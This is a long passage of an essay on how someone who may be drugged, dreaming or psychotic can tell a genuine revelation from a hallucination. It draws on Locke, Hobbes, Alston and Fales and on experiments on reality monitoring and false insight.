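# How to Tell a Genuine Oracle or Revelation from a Hallucination When Your Own Judgement May Be Faulty

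## What is the problem of checking a claimed oracle from the inside?

A claimed oracle is any source that people credit with knowledge its hearer could not get by ordinary means. It may be a voice, a vision, a spirit speaking through a medium, or a sealed device with hidden workings. The person receiving its answers has to decide whether it has such knowledge. This is hardest for someone who might be dreaming, drugged, feverish or mentally ill, because the same mind may be both inventing the answers and judging them. Checking a source "from the inside" means using only what such a person has available, including judgement that may be impaired.

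In Slate Star Codex's 2015 short story *Universal Love, Said The Cactus Person*, the narrator takes the psychedelic drug DMT and meets a cactus person and a big green bat, who have a message about universal love and transcendent joy. To test whether they are real, the narrator asks them for the prime factors of a very long number, which no human could work out unaided. They refuse, so the narrator has nothing to check when the drug wears off. Only the reader learns, in the last lines, that the beings knew the factors.

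People outside fiction also report meeting such beings. The *Survey of entity encounter experiences occasioned by inhaled N,N-dimethyltryptamine* (2020) collected 2,561 people's accounts of their most memorable encounter on DMT. Of these people, 69% reported receiving a message and 19% a prediction about the future, and most thought the being was conscious and intelligent and lived in some real but different dimension. The survey recruited only people who had met a being, so it can't show how often the drug produces such meetings. A rough idea comes from *Phenomenology and content of the inhaled N, N-dimethyltryptamine (N, N-DMT) experience*, in which beings appeared in 45.5% of 3,778 experiences posted to a Reddit forum. *A Methodology for Studying Various Interpretations of the N,N-dimethyltryptamine-Induced Alternate Reality* (Rodriguez, 2006) quotes a volunteer in a 1990s clinical study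 who insisted that the experience was "not a hallucination, but an observation".

Researchers still disagree about how to approach that claim. Mago, Deane and colleagues (2026) propose in *Computational spirits* that DMT makes perception less predictable, which inclines the brain to attribute its own activity to another agent. They take no position on whether the beings exist. In a preprint described in Neuroscience News' *The Mathematical Architecture of Altered Consciousness*, Gallimore, Hoffman and Hermansson treat the beings as possibly real and propose experiments to find out.

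### Terms

Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Revelation* (2020) borrows a scheme from the philosopher George Mavrodes, in which a claim of revelation is true only if a revealer makes some content known to an audience by some means. People can be wrong about any of these parts, so "revelation" here means a message or experience that someone takes to come from a claimed oracle, usually a divine one, whether or not it does. Similarly, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mysticism* includes "purportedly" in its definition of mystical experience so that readers can accept the definition without granting that mystics ever experience what they report.

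*Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences* gives the usual scientific definition of a hallucination as an experience like perception that occurs without corresponding stimulation from the outside world. Esquirol, who brought the word into psychiatry, also required "a thorough conviction" of perceiving something when no external object has impressed the senses, as quoted in *Neuropsychiatric symptoms in brain diseases*. By his definition, feeling convinced can hardly rule out a hallucination, because conviction is part of having one. For testing oracles, the term must also cover non-sensory content that the receiver's own mind makes but the receiver takes to come from outside. Respondents in the DMT survey often named telepathy as the channel, and a thought that seems to be someone else's raises the same problem as a voice.

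The checker is the person or procedure that tests the source's answers. Suppose a friend writes a six-digit number on a card, tells nobody, and locks the card in a drawer. "What is on the card?" is then a held-out question, because someone has fixed the answer in advance and kept it from the source and from everyone who could pass it on. A leak is an ordinary route, noticed or not, by which a correct answer could have reached the receiver. There was a leak if the receiver once glimpsed the card, forgot about it, and later "heard" the number from a spirit. Rodriguez points out a leak that is easy to miss, which is that information a person carries into a vision and brings back unchanged shows only that the person's memory works. A false pass is a check that appears to succeed although the answer is wrong or the source never gave one. This happens if the receiver, still drugged, opens the drawer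 and sees a match where the digits differ.

Some answers can be checked without a card or a drawer. A source that says a huge maze has a way through may also supply the route, which anyone can trace with a finger. The route is a certificate, extra information that lets a checker confirm an answer with far less work than finding it.

### Three questions about one message

Someone checking a claimed oracle has to ask whether its answer is true, whether the answer came from outside the receiver's mind, and whether the source is what it says it is. These questions can have different answers, but someone who hears a correct prediction from a voice that calls itself an angel may answer yes to all three and conclude that there is an angel.

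A true answer can come from a person's own mind. Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, observed that a person may see the truth of a proposition in Euclid without its being a revelation. Similarly, a geometer who solves a problem in a dream may thank an angel for a true theorem that he worked out himself.

A message can also come from outside and be false. In *Of a Christian Common-Wealth*, the third part of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes recalls a biblical prophet whose mission had been confirmed by two miracles. An older prophet lied to him, pretending to speak for God, and persuaded him to stop and eat.

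Even a true message from outside may be credited to the wrong source. Locke allowed that spirits without any divine commission might present ideas to a person in an order that shows how they connect. That person could rightly conclude that the knowledge had not come by natural means and still be wrong to credit God. In a more modern case, a sealed box relays the words of a well-informed operator, while its owner advertises it as the voice of the dead.

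Whether proof of a source's identity would also show that its message is true depends on who the source claims to be. Locke held that God can neither deceive nor be deceived, so for him proof that God had sent a message would settle its truth. Other sources come with no such guarantee. A medium's voice might really belong to a dead uncle, but he could still be mistaken about where he left his will.

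### Two places where things go wrong

A claimed oracle may be ignorant, dishonest or imaginary, and the person checking it may also misread, misremember or reason badly. A court that doubts a witness worries mostly about the witness, and it trusts its own perception when it compares the testimony with documents and other people's accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* finds nothing logically problematic in doubting another person's competence to judge. Doubting your own competence is stranger, because you have to use your judgement to conclude that it is bad.

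The hallucination and the faulty judgement may also share a cause. If a drug both produces a voice and lowers the hearer's standards, the hearer is likely to accept the voice, and checking it again alone adds much less evidence than a second witness would.

Philosophers have studied the checker's side of this problem through an example that involves no oracle. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* presents a version in which a pilot named Aisha reads her gauges and maps and calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her conclusion is correct, and her evidence strongly supports it. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to be at serious risk of hypoxia, an oxygen shortage that impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots doing such sums at that altitude get them right only half the time. She cannot dismiss this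 worry by arguing that her evidence supports "enough fuel", that she concluded "enough fuel", and that she must therefore be immune, because that argument relies on the reasoning in doubt. A colleague on the ground with the same readings does not have this problem, because Aisha's altitude gives him no reason to distrust his own sums.

Some philosophers hold that Aisha need not become less sure about the fuel. On their view, she should base her belief about the fuel on the gauges and her belief about her own reasoning on the altimeter. The objection is that if Aisha may keep trusting her conclusions, then over a run of such flights she can mark each of them correct, build up an excellent record, and decide that she was never impaired. The same objection applies to oracles, because a hearer could certify a voice by noting how often it had said things that the hearer, on reflection, found to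 be true.

A calculation adapted from the entry on self-doubt shows why a person cannot stay certain that a voice is real while admitting that she might be deluded. Suppose she is more than 99% confident that the voice is real, and knows that she is. Suppose she also grants a chance of more than 5% that she is badly miscalibrated, meaning either that her confidence is above 99% and the voice is unreal, or that her confidence is below 1% and the voice is real. She knows her confidence is not below 1%, so she must grant a chance of more than 5% that the voice is unreal. Her confidence that it is real must then be below 95%, which contradicts the 99% she started with, so if she keeps her self-doubt, she must lower her confidence in the voice.

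### Hobbes on the man who dreamed

Hobbes considered the problem from the listener's side. He wrote that for a man to say God spoke to him in a dream is "no more than to say he dreamed that ...". He explained a vision or a voice as a dream between sleeping and waking that the man failed to recognise as one, and inspiration as a strong desire to speak or a high opinion of oneself. Hobbes did not deny that God can speak in all these ways, but he argued that nobody else has to believe it on the man's word, since the man may be mistaken or even lying.

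The receiver of a supposed revelation can mostly rule out lying, but not error. Hobbes says little about the receiver in this chapter, except that those to whom God has spoken may understand well enough how it happened. An earlier passage in *Leviathan* casts some doubt on that remark. Hobbes says there that dreams are hardest to tell from waking thoughts when we don't notice that we have slept, as can happen to a fearful person with a troubled conscience who nods off in a chair. Such a person would sincerely report having had a vision.

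Hobbes's test for prophets required both a miracle and agreement with the established religion. He added that a prediction is useless as a sign if it comes due after everyone concerned is dead, a condition that any test of oracles needs. Since he also thought that miracles had ceased, his test left nobody obliged to believe another person's private revelation. The test suited a book about political authority, but it gives less help to someone who has had an apparent revelation and wants to know what happened.

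### Locke on enthusiasm

Locke wrote about that person in his chapter "Of Enthusiasm". Boespflug and Pasnau explain in *Locke on Enthusiasm* that he added it to the fourth edition of his *Essay* in 1700, when "enthusiasm" was a hostile word for misplaced confidence in private inspiration. Critics applied it especially to the Quakers, who said that an inner light guided them. Locke's argument runs as follows.

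1. The enthusiast says that he sees a truth by an inner light. Locke asks what he sees: that the proposition is true, or that God sent it? To see one is not to see the other.
2. Suppose he sees that it is true. Then it is self-evident or he has a proof, and he knows it as anybody else might. Calling it a revelation adds nothing.
3. Suppose instead that he believes it because God revealed it. That is a good reason, but it rests on a further proposition, that God did reveal it, and he needs grounds for that one.
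4. He replies that the light shows where it comes from. Locke strips off the metaphor and finds only a strong persuasion that the message is from God.
5. The enthusiast therefore believes the message because it is a revelation, and takes it for a revelation because he firmly believes it. He has gone round in a circle.

The believer could escape the circle if the strength of his conviction were itself evidence. Locke denies that it is, because people can hold false beliefs as firmly as true ones. Zealots in opposing parties are equally sure, and if their assurance proved inspiration, God would be the author of contradictory truths. St Paul was confident that he was called to persecute Christians before his conversion.

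The zealots prove that firm persuasion is not enough to show that a revelation is genuine. Locke goes further and concludes that it is no evidence at all, which follows only if people feel just as sure when they are deluded as when they are inspired. If true messages brought conviction more often than delusions do, conviction would be some evidence. Locke does say that people whom Satan misleads are as fully satisfied as people whom the Holy Spirit enlightens, but he offers this as an observation and gives no way to confirm it.

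Robert Barclay, the leading Quaker theorist, answered the charge of circularity in 1678. He argued that inward revelation is self-evident and compels a well-disposed mind to assent, just as basic principles such as non-contradiction do, and nobody demands further proof of those. Locke's reply, as Boespflug and Pasnau reconstruct it, is that in logic the mind sees how the ideas connect. A message about the Second Coming offers no such connection. It is testimony, so it needs a witness whose credentials someone can examine. Boespflug and Pasnau add that Locke, too, eventually relies on beliefs for which he can give no further reasons. He describes intuitive knowledge as irresistible, like bright sunshine, which is very close to what Barclay said about the inner light. Whether any source of belief needs an independent check before people may trust it remains in dispute.

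Locke's remedy was to test the persuasion against something "extrinsical" to it, whether reason, Scripture or an outward sign. He pointed out that Moses saw a bush burn without being consumed and heard a voice from it, but did not think this enough until his rod turned into a serpent. Gideon was sent by an angel and also asked for a sign. These checks help when the source is in doubt, but much less when the receiver's own faculties are, because Moses saw the serpent with the same eyes that had seen the bush. Locke could pass over this problem because he assumed that the receiver's faculties stay sound, writing that "God when he makes the prophet does not unmake the man." Yet he also traced enthusiasm to melancholy and to "a warmed or overweening brain", and his remedy relies on a man with such a brain to do the examining.

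Dropping Locke's assumption altogether would go too far. If perception and reasoning never worked, no check could succeed, and nobody could even learn that one had failed. The encyclopedia's entry on self-doubt contrasts Descartes, who tried to suspend all his beliefs by doubting the faculties that produced them, with Socrates, who doubted that he knew what virtue was but still trusted the tools he would use to find out. Someone checking a claimed oracle is closer to Socrates' position. They assume that ordinary perception and reasoning work at least some of the time, and they have a specific reason for suspicion, such as a drug, high altitude or a diagnosis. In the encyclopedia's example, a smirking practical joker's warning that he has drugged the coffee need not count as such a reason.

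A receiver's options depend largely on how long the impairment lasts. Rodriguez estimates that a DMT experience takes about twenty minutes, with perhaps five spent among the beings. The same person can therefore set a question while sober and check the answer once sober again. Someone with chronic psychosis may have no such clear interval and would have to rely on other people, whose reports he would still have to interpret with the mind that is in doubt.

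## Can the experience itself show that its source is real?

People who have had a revelation often say they could tell it was genuine because it was vivid and unbidden, left no room for doubt, and seemed more real than waking life. In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), the philosopher and psychologist William James called part of this the "noetic quality" of mystical states, a feeling of deep knowing. In a passage quoted in Vice's *The Insights Psychedelics Give You Aren't Always True*, he wrote that "as a rule they carry with them a curious sense of authority". Researchers still measure this feeling. *Psychedelics and Consciousness* describes a standard questionnaire on mystical experience whose topics include whether the experience seemed extraordinarily real.

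The feeling can change what people believe about the world. *Navigating groundlessness* reports that in the survey of DMT encounters, half of the people who had been atheists said they no longer were. The feeling can also accompany claims about plain matters of fact. *Towards psychedelic apprenticeship* gives the example of a woman with a scar on her hand who receives the insight that her mother put out a cigarette there when she was an infant. The insight feels true, and much in her life depends on whether she believes it, but she cannot ask her mother, who is dead.

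If the feeling reliably indicates the truth, the person who has it needs no further check. Its reliability depends on how the mind produces it and how often it accompanies something false.

### How a mind sorts what it made from what it received

In psychology, reality monitoring is the process of distinguishing what one imagined from what one perceived. Early work concerned memory. *The neural signature of reality-monitoring* summarises the theory of Johnson and colleagues, who proposed that memories are not labelled with their source, so the mind infers it from cues. Memories of real events usually contain more sensory detail, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the mental work of creating them.

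The same problem comes up in the moment, and *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) explains why with the example of turning a couch around in your mind to see whether it will fit through your front door. This only works if your imagination can use everything your perceptual system has learned about how objects move. If the brain kept a complete second copy of that system just for imagining, nobody would ever confuse imagination with perception, but the copy would waste a lot of neural tissue. Copying only the image would take less tissue, but it couldn't show how the couch would move, just as a photograph of a video game can't show what happens next in the game. Brain scans and recordings from single cells indicate that the brain instead runs its simulations on the perceptual system itself. As a result, seeing a couch in the doorway and imagining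 one there can produce much the same activity.

Dijkstra and colleagues find that neither of the two obvious ways to tell imagination from perception works every time. Imagination might leave out fine sensory detail, but people sometimes need that detail, for instance to work out whether they would like tea-flavoured jelly. Imagination might also come with a signal of deliberate control, but some images appear uninvited, and people also exert control over genuine perception when they direct their attention. Both cues therefore give only graded evidence, which the brain has to weigh.

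A person's mind can produce a voice without her intending it, just as it can replay a tune she didn't choose to think of. This weakens the argument that a revelation must be genuine because it was unwilled. If a voice comes unbidden, the hearer knows only that she did not set out to produce it.

Vividness looks more promising. Hume held that people experience vivid appearances as real and fainter ones as imaginary. His contemporary Thomas Reid thought it nonsensical to treat sensation, memory and imagination as different strengths of one thing. *Imagery*, a 2026 paper that recounts the dispute, adds that vividness can't be the only criterion, since people can vividly imagine impossible objects. Still, experiments suggest Hume was at least partly right.

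### Stripes in the noise

In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects at a certain spot on a wall, while a hidden projector cast faint pictures of the same objects onto that spot. They all took the pictures for their own imagination, apparently because they knew they were trying to imagine something. Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. One reason, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is It Real or Imagined?* (2023), is that some of them used repeated trials, and people change their answers once they know what the experimenter is looking for.

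Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this problem by giving each person only one trial that counted. Volunteers looked at flickering visual noise on their own computers and imagined a patch of tilted stripes in it. After each attempt, they rated the vividness of their image from 1 to 5. On the tenth and last attempt, without warning, a real patch of stripes gradually appeared in the noise until it was barely visible. For 146 people the real stripes had the same tilt as the imagined ones, and for 126 they were perpendicular. The researchers then asked the volunteers whether there had been stripes on the screen or only in their imagination.

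Of the people whose imagined stripes matched the real ones, 41% said the stripes were real, compared with 25% of the others. Within the matching group, those who said "real" also rated their imagery higher, at an average of 3.1 compared with 2.2 for the rest.

Dijkstra and Fleming compared these results with three models. Here X is the strength of the signal from the screen and V is the strength of the imagined signal, both for stripes of a given tilt. These definitions leave out a scaling factor.

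- If the mind keeps the two apart, the judgement depends on X alone, and it makes no difference what people imagine.
- If the mind discounts whatever it meant to imagine, as Perky's result suggests, the judgement depends on X − V. Imagining the right stripes should then make people less likely to call them real.
- If the two signals mix, the judgement depends on X + V, and people say "real" whenever the sum passes a threshold, which the simulations set at 2.5.

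Only the third model predicts that matching imagery makes people more likely to say "real" and that those who say it report more vivid imagery. Suppose someone imagines left-tilted stripes with a strength of 2, and real left-tilted stripes add 1. The total of 3 passes the threshold for seeming real. If the real stripes tilt right instead, the total for left-tilted stripes is 2 and the total for right-tilted stripes is 1, so neither passes. But if someone's imagined stripes reach 2.6, they will pass the threshold even with nothing on the screen.

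In the first experiment there was always something on the screen, so everyone who answered "real" was correct. The second experiment had no stripes, but about 40 of 339 people reported them anyway. These people had rated their last mental image as more vivid than the other participants had (2.8 against 2.3), and their imagery had also been more vivid on earlier trials. They were members of the public who looked at noise and reported a pattern they had imagined. The pattern was faint and much simpler than a big green bat with a message, but both involve the same kind of mistake.

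One result fits the model less well. In the matching group of the first experiment, people with generally vivid imagery were more likely to dismiss the real stripes as imagined, which would not happen if everyone had the same threshold. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that vivid imagery makes it harder to set a threshold that cleanly separates real from imagined, which would lead to mistakes in both directions.

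Perky may have found the opposite by chance, since her sample was small. Or the threshold may depend on what people expect. In 1910 hardly anyone would have suspected a hidden projector, so imagination was the natural explanation for a picture on the wall. If expectations do affect the threshold, a weaker signal than usual may seem real to someone who takes a drug hoping to meet beings, or who has prayed for weeks for a sign.

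If people felt less sure when they made such mistakes, certainty would be a useful guide. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, tested this with 102 people and then with another 111. Participants tried to detect faint stripes while imagining the same stripes, different ones or nothing, and rated their confidence after every answer. Imagining the same stripes made them more likely to report seeing some, as Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues (2021), in *Mistaking imagination for reality*, had found in three earlier experiments. Their confidence shifted along with this bias, as it would if they were unaware of it. When asked at the end, they showed some awareness that imagining had affected their answers. But this awareness was unrelated to how their confidence behaved on individual trials, so people can apparently know they are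 prone to an error without noticing it as it happens.

Dijkstra's group then looked for the mechanism by scanning people's brains during a similar task, in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025). There were 26 participants, according to Madhyamam's *How the brain tells imagination from reality*. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region near the temples, reflected the combined strength of what people saw and what they imagined, and changes in that activity predicted when they would confuse the two. A second region, the anterior insula, seemed to turn this signal into a yes-or-no judgement about whether something was real, according to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*. So far the evidence is only a correlation. To show that the signal causes things to seem real, researchers would have to stimulate the fusiform gyrus and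 see whether people's judgements change, which Dijkstra says is planned but technically very difficult.

Theorists also disagree about what the monitor uses to judge whether an experience is real. In a conference abstract, Dijkstra, Morales and Peters contrast a framework in which vividness is the main cue with a rival theory that posits a separate signal just for reality. Plausibility probably plays a part too. Dijkstra told Scientific American that a pink elephant is unlikely to strike you as real, however vividly you imagine it.

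### People who hallucinate

Experiments with stripes on a screen provide only limited evidence about voices and visions. Researchers have also tested people who struggle with hallucinations, and the results are less clear-cut than one might expect from the threshold model.

In *Is it inside my head?* (2026), Fivel, Lavandier and colleagues studied 23 outpatients with schizophrenia, 16 of whom had hallucinations, and 24 healthy people. The participants heard 12 words through headphones and imagined hearing 12 others. They then saw these words mixed with 12 new ones and had to identify each as heard, imagined or new. The patients did worse than the healthy people on the imagined words, but the groups did not differ significantly on the heard or new ones.

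The groups did not differ significantly in how often they mistook imagined words for heard ones relative to the reverse, so the experiment doesn't show that mistaking imagined words for heard ones explains the patients' errors. Some of those errors may have been imagined words that the patients had forgotten and so called new.

The same people also listened through headphones to growls, screams, laughs and other vocal sounds, and said whether each came from inside or outside their head. The researchers had processed some sounds to seem inside the head and others to seem as if they came from a large room. Patients made more mistakes with both kinds. They placed 22% of the "inside" sounds outside, compared with 14% for the healthy group, and only 71% of the "room" sounds outside, compared with 92%. Their scores on this task did not correlate with their scores on the words.

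For someone who hears a voice, the healthy group's results matter as much as the patients'. Healthy listeners judged that most of the "room" sounds came from the world around them, although they were wearing headphones. Across both groups, about a quarter of the angry and fearful "inside" sounds also seemed to come from outside, compared with 14% of the neutral ones. A hearer who argues that the voice must have been real because it came from across the room is relying on a judgement that a sound filter can manipulate, and fear can probably also make a voice seem to come from outside.

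Some people do recognise their hallucinations. Lewy body disease, a group of conditions that includes Parkinson's disease dementia, often makes patients see people, animals or objects that aren't there. Conti, Accinni and colleagues (2026), in *Conscious vision*, asked 32 patients how often they had been aware, while hallucinating, that they were hallucinating. Thirteen answered "always". The other 19 answered "sometimes" or "never", and the researchers classed them as unaware. Patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who hallucinate after losing some of their sight, generally know that their hallucinations aren't real.

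The unaware patients hallucinated more often and scored lower (7.5 against 11.8) on a test of executive functions, the abilities people use to plan and to control their own thinking. Of 43 comparisons of cognitive scores, only this one remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Conti and colleagues also found that the unaware patients' brain scans showed weaker coupling, on the right side, between visual areas and areas that respond to unexpected events. They scanned 32 patients, each at a single point in the disease, so they can't tell whether the weak coupling causes the lack of awareness.

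Thirteen patients out of 32 is encouraging, but it doesn't show that real and unreal experiences feel different, because the interview recorded only whether patients knew that a figure was unreal, not how they knew. A patient might notice something odd about how the figure looks, or might reason that there cannot be a stranger on the sofa because the door is locked. That reasoning relies on knowledge about the world, which the patient can use even when the figure looks perfectly solid.

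This kind of awareness also tends to fail when it is most needed. Lewy body patients usually have it in the early stages, then recognise hallucinations only in retrospect, and later lose it altogether. Someone with sound perception and a patient who can't recognise hallucinations would both say that none of their visions has ever seemed false, so saying this doesn't show that a person's perception is sound.

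### False insights

Many revelations are thoughts that come with a certainty that they are true, without any vision or voice. Psychologists study a small everyday version of this, the "aha" people feel when they suddenly see the answer to a puzzle.

Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, tested whether this feeling can make an idea seem truer even when the feeling comes from something unrelated. They showed people claims that nobody could show to be true or false, each with its last word scrambled, such as "Free will is a powerful oinliusl". People had 15 seconds to unscramble the word. They then saw the full sentence ("illusion"), rated its truth from 1 to 12, and said whether they had had an aha moment.

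People gave claims an average truth rating of 7.21 when they had an aha moment and 6.35 when they didn't. A second sample gave almost the same result. Unscrambling a word is no reason to think that free will is an illusion, but the claim seemed truer when unscrambling the word came with an aha.

People reported their aha moments after rating the claims, so perhaps already believing a claim made them more inclined to report one. Two comparisons count against this. People randomly assigned to get anagrams rated the claims higher on average than people who just read the claims (6.62 against 5.75). And in another experiment, when people solved the anagram and then waited ten seconds before seeing the claim, the aha made no significant difference. The effect is real but short-lived and small, less than one point on a 12-point scale, and it came from a feeling much weaker than anything James had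 in mind.

The feeling of insight is some evidence that an answer is right. In the same experiments, people were more likely to have solved the anagrams that gave them an aha. *The Aha! Glow* (2026) reviews similar results for magic tricks, picture puzzles and word problems, and Laukkonen and colleagues think people learn to trust the feeling because it is usually right. But Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, found that incorrect solutions also brought an aha, though it was weaker and people were less certain than when they were correct. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, produced false insights on purpose. They primed people with related words, then gave them anagrams, some of which looked like another word on the same theme but had a different solution. The great majority of false ahas came with these lookalikes.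 These false insights felt weaker than true ones on average, so a strong feeling is more likely to be right than a weak one, at least for anagrams.

Outside the laboratory, the difference can disappear. Laukkonen and colleagues quote the mathematician John Nash, who had schizophrenia and believed that aliens were recruiting him to save the world. When asked why he believed this, he said that his ideas about supernatural beings "came to me the same way that my mathematical ideas did". Nash had unusually good reason to trust his insights, since some of them won him a Nobel prize.

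Psychedelics may produce false insights as well. Vice reports that the neuroscientist Manoj Doss thinks they can probably evoke the feeling of profound insight on its own. Most of the evidence on the drugs themselves is about memory, and it is mixed. *Psychedelics and autobiographical memory* cites work by Doss and colleagues suggesting that the drugs distort the sense of familiarity, which could lead people to "recognise" things they had never encountered. It also notes that people on psychedelics have reported remembering their own birth and past lives. But *Ayahuasca enhances the formation of hippocampal-dependent episodic memory* tested 24 members of a church that drinks ayahuasca, a brew containing DMT, and found no increase in false memories. Their accuracy improved, though that may have been due to practice at the test, and they were not typical users, having taken ayahuasca more than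 500 times on average.

*REBUS and the Anarchic Brain* suggests that the most pragmatic position may be to accept such insights as "psychologically real", in the sense that they close a gap in a person's understanding, without pressing the question of whether they are true. That may be good advice for a therapist, but it doesn't help the woman with the scar, who wants to know whether her mother burned her.

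### Using vividness to check vividness

If reality monitoring works roughly as Dijkstra and Fleming propose, a vision seems real because its signal was strong enough to pass a threshold. A person who then argues that the vision must be real because it was so vivid is using the same signal twice, so the vividness is not an independent check on her first judgement.

The rival theory, in which the brain uses a separate signal to mark an experience as real, doesn't solve her problem. A drug or a disease might trigger that signal by mistake, and she would have only the signal to judge by from the experience itself.

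Vividness is still useful evidence in ordinary life. Suppose that on a normal day 95% of the things people perceive seem fully vivid, and only 1% of the things they imagine do. Vividness then favours perception by 95 to 1, and people are right to rely on it without a thought. If a drug makes half of their imagined scenes fully vivid, the ratio drops to about 2 to 1. If it makes 95% of them vivid, the ratio is 1 to 1 and vividness is no evidence at all, which is what Locke said about firm persuasion. People who have successfully trusted their eyes all their lives have done so almost entirely under the first set of odds, so their success is little evidence that vividness is reliable under the others.

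These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the true figures for DMT beings or divine voices. To measure them, researchers would need a set of revelations they already knew to be genuine, so they could compare how genuine and false ones felt. A believer who says that true revelations have a special quality needs the same set. Without it, she may have noticed only that she believes the revelations that felt convincing.

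The feeling that an experience was *more* real than waking life is, if anything, weaker evidence of a real source than vividness is. People have checked enough vivid experiences to learn what vividness indicates. They have no such stock of checked cases for the feeling of extraordinary reality, because ordinary perception hardly ever produces it.

Dismissing a faint or wavering experience as imagination would also be risky. The stripes in the first experiment were really there, but 59% of the people who were imagining matching stripes said no real stripes were there.

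Some revelations have been right about the receiver's own mind. *How do psychedelics impact people with a history of non-affective psychosis?* reports interviews in which six people said that a psychedelic experience had helped them see that their hallucinations or delusions were false. One of them, John, took DMT while psychotic. He said the trip told him to go to the doctor because he was trusting his mind and it wasn't reliable. He went, got an antipsychotic, and recovered. If the message was true, John had reason to distrust the mind that had received it, but he didn't have to settle that by himself, because the doctor could examine him.

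## Must a source be checked before it may be trusted?

John went to a doctor without first proving that doctors are reliable. Nobody can check everything before trusting anything, and most people have never checked their eyesight except by looking again. If they may trust their eyes without an independent check, perhaps they may trust a revelation too. In *Contemporary Debates in Philosophy of Religion* (Peterson and VanArragon, 2020), William Alston argues that an experience of God can justify beliefs about God unless there is good reason to doubt it, while Evan Fales argues that it can't do so until somebody has checked what caused it.

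### Innocent until proved guilty

Alston's main example is a Swiss man he calls Bonnet, whose account William James had published. Bonnet felt God's goodness and power pass through him, begged to devote his life to God's will, and felt a reply telling him to do that will from day to day. He saw and heard nothing, but he doubted the experience no more than he would have doubted seeing an oak tree. Alston grants that Bonnet could have been wrong, since people mistake cows for cars at dusk, and some think God is telling them to murder postal workers while others perceive God as supremely loving.

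Even so, Alston thinks Bonnet may believe what he seems to perceive until there is a good enough reason against it. Alston takes this rule from Richard Swinburne, who called it the principle of credulity. Such a reason can be a rebutter, which suggests that the belief is false, or an underminer, which suggests that the experience isn't trustworthy on this occasion. If you seem to see an elephant in your front yard, learning that there are no elephants in the area would be a rebutter, and learning that your eyesight is failing would be an underminer.

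Alston's main argument for the principle is that without it we would have to distrust all experience, including sight. The natural way to show that the senses are reliable is to point to their success, which he illustrates with an example about milk.

1. By using our senses, we learn that milk sours more slowly when it is cold.
2. We predict that a bottle in the refrigerator will outlast a bottle on the counter.
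3. The prediction comes true.
4. Senses that lead to correct predictions must be telling us roughly what is going on.

Step 3 already relies on the senses, because somebody had to look at, smell or taste the milk to find out that the prediction had come true. Alston calls this epistemic circularity: relying on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable. He thinks every otherwise promising argument for the reliability of the senses has this flaw. We therefore have to trust them before we can prove anything about them, and Alston sees no principled reason to refuse the same initial trust to Bonnet's experience.

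Alston (1992), in *The autonomy of religious experience*, applies the same reasoning to tests. He imagines reporting a morel, a wild mushroom, at a certain spot in a forest. If fifty competent people look there and find nothing, there was no morel. But people know this is a good test only because they have learned through their senses that morels stay put and that anyone with normal sight can see them. In Alston's phrase, the practice of sense perception "grades its own examinations".

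Alston says Christians have likewise built their tests on what they believe they have learned about God. A message should fit God's character as the community understands it, and over time the receiver should become the sort of person God wants. If Alston reported that God had told him to kill all the phenomenologists he could find, practically all Christians would reject the message because it doesn't fit. They don't require everyone else present to perceive God too, since they don't expect God to appear to everyone all the time. Alston calls insisting on that requirement "epistemic imperialism", meaning that it judges one way of forming beliefs by the rules of another. Nobody applies such a requirement to introspection, since I can't refute your claim to feel excited by standing where you stood and feeling calm.

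Experiences of God are also rarer than sense experiences and much less detailed. Alston replies that insights like Einstein's are rare too, and that smelling hot tar gives you real information, though far less than looking across a valley.

In its full form, this defence applies the presumption of innocence only to "socially established" practices, with tests that a community has worked out over time. A private oracle, such as a voice that one man has recently started to hear, doesn't belong to such a practice unless he lives in a tradition that has ways of testing voices. Without such a tradition, he has to fall back on the plain principle of credulity, which covers individual experiences. Alston also holds that a practice can lose its standing, for example if its results keep contradicting each other or those of a more firmly established practice.

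### More than one possible cause

Fales (2000), in *Do Mystics See God?*, argues that to know what you are perceiving, you have to rule out the other things that could have caused the same experience. You perceive a thing only if it helped to cause your experience in the right way, and an experience, like any effect, can have more than one possible cause. He imagines finding a skinned cat on a lawn. The body alone is compatible with many explanations, but a knife with the cat's blood on it, fingerprints or a sober witness would narrow them down.

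Fales calls this cross-checking and describes three ways of doing it. Suppose a woman hears a voice in her kitchen at night.

- **She can vary the circumstances.** If she hears the voice only after taking sleeping tablets, and hears it then in any room, the tablets are a likelier cause than anything in the kitchen. Fales refers here to the methods of the philosopher John Stuart Mill for picking out causes.
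- **She can look for other effects.** Different causes leave different traces. An intruder might also leave footprints and set the dog barking, which a dream would not.
- **She can trace the mechanism.** If she suspects a neighbour's radio, she can find out whether sound carries through the wall, and whether the voice stops when the neighbour turns the radio off.

One objection is that people don't do any of this when they see that the refrigerator is white. Fales replies that they once had to learn to see refrigerators, and that their brains now compare sights, touches and movements too quickly for them to notice. That is plausible psychology, but it doesn't prove his stronger claim that only such hidden checking justifies perceptual beliefs. He doesn't need that claim to criticise the mystics, because he also argues that there are specific reasons to distrust their experiences even if experience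 deserves some initial trust.

Fales does not claim that cross-checking would satisfy a thorough sceptic, since someone who pinches himself to find out whether he is dreaming may only be dreaming the pinch. He sets this doubt aside for everyone, and allows the mystic the same ordinary reasoning from effects to causes that other people use.

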